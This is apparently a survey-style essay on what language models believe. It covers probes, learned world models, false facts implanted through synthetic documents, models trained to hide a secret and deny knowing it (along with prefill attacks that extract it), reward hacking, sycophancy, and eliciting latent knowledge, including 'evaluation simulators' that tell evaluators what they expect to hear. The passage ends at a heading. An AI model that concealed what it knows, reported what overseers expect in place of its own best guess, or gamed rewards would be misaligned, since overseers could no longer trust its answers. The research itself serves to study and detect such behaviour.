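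A compass bearing can be plotted on a circle, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0). A probe that reads only the second number can distinguish north from south but not east from west. A linear probe for the bearing in degrees would also do poorly, because 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers but almost the same direction. Beckmann and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states for each of 16 bearings and found the plane in which the averages formed a circle. They could read the bearing from this plane with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction, the taxi went that way. After they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

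Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using a non-linear encoding. Each symbol had its own direction in the hidden state, and the size of the state along that direction gave the symbol's place in the sequence. But they knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown that a non-linear representation played this kind of causal role. Such an encoding could therefore explain why a probe fails on a pretrained model, but researchers shouldn't assume that it does.

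### Facts worked out on demand

Most people have never memorised that 27 + 64 = 91, because they can work it out. A language model could work out many facts in the same way instead of storing them, and a probe would then find such a fact only if it were applied after the model had computed it.

On Villuri and colleagues' logic questions, how well probes worked depended heavily on the layer they read. The small model couldn't have stored its verdicts on the conclusions in advance, because they depended on premises in the prompt. Up to layer 4, probes could barely distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.60. By layer 16, the AUC had reached about 0.95.

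A network can also navigate without storing a map. Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models to move around grids. One that learned to predict random walks developed a map-like representation of space. Models that learned to produce shortest paths relied instead on the directions in the prompt at every layer. (One way to do this is to keep a running total of moves, so that three steps right, two up and one left become two right and two up.) Training one of these models further on random walks helped it handle new cases but did not change its strategy. A probe for a map could fail on such a model even when the model's routes were good.

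### Many partial rules

A model might also add without computing a carry. Suppose one rule estimates that 27 + 64 is between 87 and 95, and another gives the last digit, 1. Only 91 satisfies both. By 2024, researchers had reported that language models use collections of heuristics in arithmetic. If Llama 3.1 8B adds this way, the search for a carry failed because the model doesn't compute one.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes later research suggesting that the Othello network also relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that combine into a usually reliable prediction. This is compatible with the probe results, because such a collection of rules can still produce a clean representation of the board.

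However, the network doesn't always need the whole board to identify legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified them at an earlier layer than the complete board, and did so more often towards the end. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule may be enough. But changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

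### Tests that a guesser can pass

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an example in which reliable answers are not evidence that a program represents the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, as in Connect Four, but they continue until the board is full, and any column that still has room is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The program keeps no record of the board, so a probe that found no representation of it would be correct.

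They propose two better tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different positions, the model should allow some continuation after one sequence but not after the other. The random program fails the second test because it treats every position alike.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi journeys through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time and often found good routes. But the map the researchers reconstructed from a network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also handled detours badly. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real street map.

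Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the network trained on random walks and found a much better map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the hidden states, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also shifted the represented position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. It did in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. When they activated an intersection and gave the network a move, the activation of the correct next intersection usually increased the most.

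The errors came mainly from the network losing track of its position on the map. It has to fit 4,516 intersection directions into 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other direction is 48 degrees. At that angle, a state that points exactly along one direction also scores 0.67 on the other, out of a maximum of 1. This overlap is usually harmless because intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same moves. But on journeys to distant destinations, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakened and interference from other intersections could produce an illegal move. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

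Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. For every pair, they could read the correct intersection from the hidden states after both routes, including 94 pairs that had failed Vafa and colleagues' test of whether the same continuations were allowed. The test measured how hard the rest of the journey was more than whether the network represented its location correctly. Someone who draws a map from a driver's wrong turns can't tell whether the driver has a bad map or has lost their place on a good one. These findings don't show that every route-finding network has a good map, and Baumgartner and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that networks trained on shortest paths do.

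### Ten cities and an eleventh

Ten cities can illustrate the difference between a stored order and separate associations. From north to south, they are Oslo, Copenhagen, London, Paris, Rome, Cairo, Mumbai, Bangkok, Nairobi and Sydney. They form 45 pairs, so there are 45 questions of the form "Which is farther north, Rome or Cairo?" A model that stores a position for each city and compares positions gets every question right, and so does a model that stores the 45 answers separately.

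Some of these questions are also easy to answer without either kind of knowledge. A model could get 25 of the 45 questions right by assuming that European cities are north of the others. Guessing on the other 20 would bring its expected score to 35, or 78%.

A probe might not distinguish the models that answer all 45 correctly. Suppose that, in the model with separate associations, the hidden state for each city contains nine numbers, one for each comparison, set to 1 if the city is farther north and 0 if it is not. Adding them gives 9 for Oslo, 8 for Copenhagen and so on down to 0 for Sydney. A linear probe can do this addition and recover the order, although the model never adds the numbers.

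Teaching both models about an eleventh city, using only the facts that it is south of Rome and north of Cairo, creates ten new questions. The model with positions can place the new city between Rome and Cairo and answer all ten. The model with separate associations has learned two answers and has to guess the other eight, so it should get about six right. But if it can reason before answering, it can also get all ten right, for example by combining the facts that Oslo is north of Rome and Rome is north of the new city. The test is therefore more informative if the models have to answer immediately, although a large model might still combine two facts without writing anything down.

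Researchers could also change the representation of Cairo. In the model with positions, moving Cairo north of Oslo should reverse all five comparisons with the European cities. In the model with separate associations, changing one association should reverse only one answer.

Storing positions also takes much less memory than storing associations when there are many cities. A thousand cities require a thousand positions but 499,500 associations, one for each pair. This gives some reason to expect stored positions in a model that answers questions about many cities, but not in one trained on only ten.

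### When a decoder can find anything

If a simple probe fails, researchers can try a more powerful one, but a more powerful probe can succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the decoding map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm can be "found" in a network that performs the task. The theorem applies to tests that change hidden states as well as those that only read them. Its main assumptions are that no two prompts produce exactly the same hidden state, that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

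A decoder could work as a lookup table. Because every prompt has its own hidden state, the decoder could identify the prompt from that state and look up the value the algorithm would have computed. To simulate a change in that value, it could look up another state that makes the network give the required answer. The decoder would then contain the algorithm, regardless of what the network was doing.

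Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that a sufficiently complex map can match an algorithm to a language model that has learned nothing. In one example from their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct continuation is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear and uses that order to choose the recipient. The map matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random parameters, but the match broke down on names that weren't in the map's training data.

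Geiger and colleagues accept that such a map can count as an implementation of the algorithm, but say it may explain very little. They think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, if a child succeeds at a matching game by checking whether two things are the same, the child should also succeed when the game uses arrows instead of faces. This requirement is sensible, and the eleventh city helps test whether a decoder meets it, because a decoder that has memorised 45 answers has no basis for predicting the next ten.

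Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Parasite Features* searched again for the missing carry with a slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and slant two dimensions of the hidden state. This time the search seemed to succeed, and swapping the supposed carry changed the model's answer as expected. But the map had combined two directions at right angles to each other, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changed the answer by ten. Deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

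The same method also found a feature in an English language model that made the verb plural when the subject was a woman and singular when it was a man. English has no such rule, and there is no reason to think the model follows one. Changing an answer by altering a representation is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses that representation. Researchers should also check whether removing the representation makes the model worse. Even this isn't decisive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

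### What the two accounts make of a failed probe

A dispositionalist does not treat a failed probe as evidence in itself against a belief, but the mechanism still helps predict how far the pattern of answers extends. The model with 45 separate associations may believe each comparison but lack many of the dispositions that go with understanding the cities' order.

Representationalists have to decide which explanation is correct. If the model uses an encoding that the probe can't read, they can attribute the belief and look for a better probe. If the model works out the answer on demand, they can say that it has the belief while the result is in its hidden states, or that it already believed the fact tacitly. If the answers come from many partial rules, the case is harder to accommodate. A representationalist can deny that the model has the general belief, much as Fodor could deny that the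 chess program believed it should bring its queen out early.

Defenders of representational accounts can also reply that an encoding may be spread across many neurons and still represent something, as Clark and Smolensky argued against Ramsey, Stich and Garon. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that took two pairs of objects and classified whether both pairs matched or neither did, as opposed to only one. No group of neurons corresponded to "the first two match", but they found a pattern that did by rotating the space of hidden states.

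This reply works if the network uses the scattered pattern as a unit. If changing the pattern for Cairo changes all the relevant comparisons together, it is reasonable to say that the model represents Cairo's position, however many neurons are involved. If each answer depends on a different rule, the rules don't represent Cairo's position just because together they give the right answers. Millière and Buckner similarly require that a world model's structure match its subject and that the system's success depend on that structure. A representationalist who drops this requirement and counts any mechanism that produces the right answers as a representation no longer disagrees with the dispositionalist about which models have beliefs.

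## Facts planted by training

Researchers can train a language model on a claim they have made up or know to be false. They then know where the model got the claim, how often it appeared and in what wording, and they can both question the model about it and probe the model's hidden states for it. By contrast, nobody can say exactly how a commercial model learned that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The sentence may have appeared thousands of times in its training text, or the model may have pieced the fact together from descriptions of roads and borders.

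Researchers who train a fact into a model still don't know whether the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether training has instilled a belief requires much the same tests as checking for a belief the model already had. Implanted facts therefore can't settle what belief is, but they make it easier to find out why two tests disagree.

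### Memorised but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a work location. Anya Briar Forger, for example, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, always with the facts in the same order, and trained small language models on these biographies alone. They then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

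The models had also memorised the biographies of the second half, but their average accuracy on questions about these people was only 9.7%, according to the next part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Accuracy rose to over 96% when the training text included five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled. Without that variety, neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem.

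Probes helped to explain the difference. After varied training, a nearly linear probe could read a person's details from the hidden state at the person's name. After training on a single biography per person, it mostly could not, because the information was spread across the other words of the biography. This makes sense because a model that always sees the university after the birth date and birth city can use that whole passage to predict it. If the order varies, the model sometimes has to predict the university from the name alone, as it must when answering a question.

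A dispositionalist would not say that a model trained on only one biography per person believes that Forger studied at MIT, because it can do little more than complete Forger's biography. A representationalist would have trouble finding a representation of the university that the model could use for anything else. But the parameters must contain the fact, since the model can recite it. So a model may have stored a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly and a probe fails to find it.

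Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on what else it has learned. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved accuracy for the rest. A model's answers about Forger can therefore improve without any new text about her.

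### Three ways to implant a false fact

Forger's biography contradicted nothing the models had learned before. A false fact usually contradicts something a model has already learned, and some are harder to implant than others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. One kind concerns events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and another concerns events after it.

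| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept the fact.

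The simplest method was prompting. Another language model wrote 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME that changes the parameters linking one concept to another. AlphaEdit handles only short claims, so they had to split each description into single sentences.

The third method was synthetic-document training. A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that took the false fact for granted. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web pages made Llama less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact.

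Variety mattered here too. On direct questions, 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as the same number of more varied documents, but the varied documents did much better on questions that depended on the fact without mentioning it.

### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measure it by the fact's generality, its robustness, and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles that of genuine knowledge.

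Generality is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

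To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. For the internal measure, they trained a truth probe on 200 general statements and applied it to the implanted claim and to the truth it replaced. They counted the implanting as successful only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the truth as false.

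They also used a stricter, adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had not trained the model on. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could succeed by recognising anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

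| Measure | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | High, but weaker for egregious facts | Low | High, but weaker for egregious facts |
| Robustness | Drops sharply under challenge | Low | High, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly fooled, except by the most egregious facts | Mostly not fooled | Mostly fooled, except by the most egregious facts |
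| Adversarial probe | Detects the false facts | Detects the false facts | Misses all the after-cutoff facts and 3 of 5 before-cutoff facts |

Direct editing did badly on all of the measures. It often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest, and making more edits per claim did not reliably help.

The two accounts differ on prompted models. A prompted model used the false fact in its work, and the ordinary probe classified the fact as true, but the model gave it up when challenged. One model that had accepted the false Kansas result was told that the text contained errors, and it replied that the amendment had failed with 59% of voters against it. This looks much more like acceptance than belief, and the ordinary probe did not distinguish them. Probing the models while telling them to doubt what they had learned helped, because the readings then fell further for prompted models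 than for models trained on documents.

Models trained on documents were much steadier. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference to a version of Qwen3-32B, which switched between the true and false accounts partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Showing a model a search result with the true account weakened the false belief considerably. But a search result with the false account similarly weakened the true belief of the original model, which had learned it in the ordinary way, so this weakness is not specific to implanted facts.

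Behaviour and the adversarial probe give conflicting evidence about the subtle facts. Models trained on synthetic documents used these facts and defended them, but the probe could still tell them from true ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the models disbelieved the facts. When they broke the probe's direction down into features, some responded to conspiracy theories and hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' style.

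The probe's failure to detect any of the after-cutoff facts is not strong evidence of deep belief either. The model had never read what really happened, so its parameters held no true account that conflicted with the false one. The researchers had also picked surprising events, and the false versions mostly said these events didn't happen, so they seemed likely even before the model was trained on them. The three before-cutoff facts are better evidence, because the original training text contradicted them.

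The probes show that the model represents an implanted fact in much the same way as a true one, and the behavioural tests show that the model acts on it. But nobody has shown that the representation causes the behaviour. The researchers did not test whether altering the direction that a probe read would change the model's answers about cakes or Kansas.

### The model that learned the wrong law of gravity

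Gravity follows an inverse square law, so doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, it would fall to an eighth. The model trained on documents about the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

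The researchers told the gravity model that the text came from another model with some false beliefs, and this hint may have led it to reject the false law. But the hint alone doesn't make a model reject what it has learned, because the model trained on the Kansas story received the same hint and raised a minor objection about the timing of an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A useful control would be to give the gravity model a text with the correct law and the same hint. If it rejected that law too, this would suggest that the hint leads it to criticise a text whether or not the text is correct.

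A model's other knowledge is also hard to reconcile with an inverse cube law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes about 12 years to orbit it. Under an inverse cube law it would take about 27 years, even if the Earth's year stayed the same. The synthetic documents can explain away a few such conflicts, but the model has read about the planets in many other documents. It needs only the formula to solve a problem, but has reason to compare the formula with everything else it knows when looking for errors.

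On Schwitzgebel's account, this would be an in-between belief, like Geraldine's about her son. The usual excuses for behavior that doesn't fit a belief don't seem to apply, because the model uses the law well beyond textbook problems. Its rejection of the law may not be limited to criticism either, since models trained on egregious facts also tended to reject them when shown the true and false accounts side by side.

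Moore and Botterill would probably say that the model has two contradictory beliefs, the old law and the new one, and that the task determines which it retrieves. Researchers could test this. If the model stores the laws separately, weakening its representation of the inverse square law should make it worse at criticising the text but leave its problem-solving unchanged. If the same change affected both, the case for two beliefs would be much weaker. The dispositional description is accurate either way, but it doesn't predict which result will occur.

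### Pretending to believe

A model trained on false documents might learn to play the part of someone who believes them. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against this by putting models in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. Models that had only been told to pretend to believe the false facts dropped the subtle ones, and those about events before the knowledge cutoff, much more readily than models trained on documents.

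The researchers also trained a model to pretend, using conversations whose instructions said the facts were false but told it to act as if they were true. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer accepted the facts. Warnings alone had much less effect. When every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the model accepted the egregious facts less but the others almost as much as before. The researchers suggest that training a model to pretend changes how it plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

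Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact, and tested the model on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on the facts too, but it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

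They also examined which words the model's middle layers pushed towards while it answered. In the original model, words like "false" and "wrong" were noticeably stronger for false facts than for true ones. In the trained model, they were about equally weak for both. This suggests the trained model no longer marked the false facts as false, though it might equally have stopped assessing them. The trained model also gave way to objections more often than models trained on a single fact.

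The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on facts without mentioning the prompt. Its belief rate rose further, and on some tests matched that of models trained on one fact, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust. In a dispositional test, a few answers serve as evidence about many others that nobody has checked. Those answers are no longer good evidence if researchers have trained the model to give them.

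Researchers can test a model's beliefs by checking how they affect what it learns later, which the training that planted them did not target. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn reward without doing what its developers wanted. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, but telling them during training that the hacks are acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect with synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but they still behaved badly in other situations after learning to hack.

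Jose and Stastny found that documents could predictably steer later learning when they created a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. The belief that reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so the comparison with false facts is loose. Still, egregiously false facts were fragile in a similar way. A model that gives the right opinion when asked may lack one of the less obvious dispositions that go with holding it.

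### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed coded instructions, such as one to reply in Polish, without revealing them. A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Its training data never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the advice.

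The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked the third model questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, and it did about as well as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt. They then had a smaller model guess each secret using various methods.

The most successful method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well, perhaps because it had learned to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant. On direct questions, these two methods recovered the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They did much worse with the secret word, though asking for it in another language helped. Long prompts full of examples of assistants revealing secrets had little effect.

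Methods that read the hidden states also helped, but less. They often found signs of the secret during ordinary requests, and found little or nothing in the original models. They did worse when someone asked about the secret directly, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. In the philosophers' terms, it may have a standing belief that the user is a woman but no occurrent one while it outputs a denial, so a probe applied only then could miss the secret.

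A dispositionalist can treat the secret-keeping model much like the Muscovite who applauds the purges. It denies a belief when questioned, but its advice and completed sentences fit that belief. The completed sentences matter because a model could give advice suited to women out of habit, without representing anything about the user. That habit alone would not explain why it names the right gender when someone else starts the sentence. A representationalist can agree, and would add that the model must represent the secret somewhere to use it.

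The secrets in these models may be easier to find than one learned in ordinary training. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained two of the models without unrelated conversations, which made the secret word unrealistically easy to find in the hidden states. Mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations reduced this effect. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets from longer and more varied training could be more spread out inside a model and harder to find.

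### Facts that nobody planted

Training on synthetic documents that repeat a false claim thousands of times in a short period can similarly make a model overuse that claim. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on such documents alone sometimes mentioned the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions, and that traces of it appeared in their hidden states even when they processed unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A probe result on such a model may reflect these side effects as well as the implanted fact.

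Models also learn implanted facts later than ordinary ones. A model normally learns where Burundi is along with everything else, whereas most implanted facts have to displace something a finished assistant has already learned. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tries to reduce this difference by training a base model on the new material and transferring the resulting change to its post-trained version. But even a perfectly successful implant shows only that a model can hold a belief in a certain way, and the model may hold its ordinary beliefs differently.

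Another approach is to search a model's ordinary training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is all public. They searched the data for the names of people, places and other subjects, and wrote multiple-choice questions about subjects that appeared either very often or exactly once. They also trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to separate correct from incorrect answers.

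| Parameters | Correct answers, common names | Correct answers, names seen once | Probe score, common names | Probe score, names seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 87% | 54% | 82% | 84% |
| 13 billion | 88% | 61% | 83% | 82% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

Answers about names seen once were much less accurate, but the probe scores were no lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models store rare facts that they often fail to retrieve, and that larger models retrieve more of them. If each question had four options and a model guessed whenever it failed to retrieve the fact, the smallest model's 54% accuracy would mean that it retrieved about 38% of the rare facts, and the largest model's 68% would mean that it retrieved about 58%.

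The 84% and 54% figures measure different things, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly, so the gap between them is not a direct measure of hidden knowledge. A probe that can classify a given answer as correct or incorrect may not be able to pick the right answer out of four. For instance, it might only detect that the model is unsure, which would help to predict the model's mistakes but not to correct them.

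Worked examples give better evidence that the smallest model had stored facts it didn't retrieve. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on names seen once from 54% to 63%. On questions about events after its training data ended, five examples raised accuracy by only two to four points. This is what we would expect if the examples helped it retrieve facts it already had. However, the questions about later events were unusually hard, because the researchers had removed any that a model could answer without seeing the options.

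Even with the full training data, it is hard to count how often a fact appears. Ye and colleagues searched for exact strings of text, so a person whose name appears once might also appear under a nickname or another spelling. In the experiment with invented biographies, the models needed that kind of variation to use a fact to answer a question, and could only recite the fact without it.

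## Proofs about eliciting latent knowledge

When researchers plant a fact in a model, they know whether its answers about that fact are true. But they would most like to question models about things people can't check, where a model's knowledge would be most useful and its lies hardest to catch. This problem is usually called ELK, after *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

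### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they like best. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks fine.

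It seems the predictor must take the swap into account to predict that video correctly. The proposal is therefore to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for plans they understand, so the reporter has to learn from those plans and generalise to the rest.

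Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two reporters always agree in training because the person is always right there. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe.

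Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the translator, and for each one tried to think of a case where it would fail. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, defining "diamond" might take more space than modelling a person.

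Another idea is to penalise reporters that answer only after the predictor has finished the video, since the theft happens before the camera records its results. This can fail if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate, so the penalty would favour a reporter that reports what people will believe.

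These cases show that particular methods could fail, but they do not show that ELK is unsolvable. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

### What the predictor is supposed to know

The example assumes that a predictor knows the diamond is gone if it gets the tampered video right. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgment, but they list signs that together suggest a system knew a better answer than the one it gave. Some signs are dispositional. For instance, the system understands how people use the relevant words, and answers correctly when people can work out the answer themselves. Others are closer to representationalism. For instance, some feature of the system's computation reliably tracks the diamond and helps make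 its predictions good, which amounts to the condition of use.

A case with all of these signs should satisfy both accounts, so Christiano and colleagues could study ELK without choosing between them. Cases with only some of the signs are harder to judge. Suppose a predictor has seen thousands of thefts and learned that a certain series of actions is always followed by a normal-looking video. It predicts the video correctly, but nothing inside it tracks the diamond. A representationalist would say it doesn't know the diamond is gone, and a perfect translator would have nothing to translate. A dispositionalist would want to test it further, perhaps by asking what the camera would show if someone hit the supposed diamond with a hammer.

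### Belief as a causal model

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem more precisely with causal influence diagrams, in which variables are joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables describe the environment, some are decisions by the AI (which they call the agent), and one, the utility, measures how well the agent has done. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

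The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. A variable is latent for anyone who doesn't observe it directly, and in ELK "latent" means latent for the people asking the questions. The developers don't know whether it was sunny, so they can't reward the AI for being right about the sunshine, only for agreeing with their own best guess.

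Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a second diagram, which shows the environment as the agent takes it to be. An answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ is honest if no other value $\hat{y}$ is more probable on the agent's own diagram, given what it has observed:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid \text{observations})$$

Under this definition, an honest agent can say something it thinks is probably false. If it gives sunshine a probability of 40%, and rain and fog 30% each, its honest answer is "sunshine". Friedl and colleagues defined honesty in terms of best guesses because language models usually make plain assertions rather than list probabilities.

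### Why feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty

Suppose the weather reporter's developers assume that a day was sunny if it was warm and dry, and train the AI only on reports from the summer. The AI understands the weather better than they do, and can tell that a cold, dry, still day was probably sunny too.

| Day | Developers' best guess | AI's best guess | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
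| Warm and dry | Sunny | Sunny | Yes |
| Warm and wet | Cloudy | Cloudy | Yes |
| Cold, dry and still | Cloudy | Sunny | No |

An honest agent gives its own best guess and earns full reward on both kinds of summer day. An evaluation simulator, Friedl and colleagues' term for an agent that gives the developers' best guess, also earns full reward on both. The developers' feedback in training was always correct, but they couldn't use it to tell the two agents apart. On the first cold, still day, the honest agent answers "sunny" and the simulator answers "cloudy", although it also thinks the day was sunny.

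Friedl and colleagues prove the general version, which they illustrate with an AI that checks computer code. Suppose a training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do perfectly in training, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator. As in the weather example, they describe two goals, being right and matching the evaluator, show that both reward the same answers throughout training, and find a situation outside training where the two goals reward different answers.

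Predictable mistakes by the evaluator in training make the result worse. Adding cold, still days labelled "cloudy" would lower the honest agent's reward, so every agent that did perfectly would be a simulator. Random mistakes by the developers need not have this effect, because the AI can't learn to predict them.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A method counts as indifferent if, for all its developers know, it might produce either agent. The theorem gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. It also has little to do with honesty in particular, since Friedl and colleagues derive it from a more general result. The same kind of problem arises if every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and nothing else does, because a network might then learn to recognise grass instead of cows.

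The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use other grounds to choose an agent, such as inspecting its hidden states or favouring simpler networks. It assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of identifying a diamond when the AI's model describes the world in atoms. The theorem therefore shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but not that such feedback usually fails.

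In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make honest answers more likely by telling a model how reliable its feedback was. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether a user's one-digit sums were correct, and partly rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the prompts described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a description the model had never seen in training. It approved 22% of wrong sums, compared with 48% for a model trained without these descriptions, although three of the nine training runs showed little improvement. This is a useful result about sycophancy, but anyone can check a one-digit sum. On a question that people can't check, the model might still learn to predict what a careful human evaluator would think.

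### World models recovered from choices

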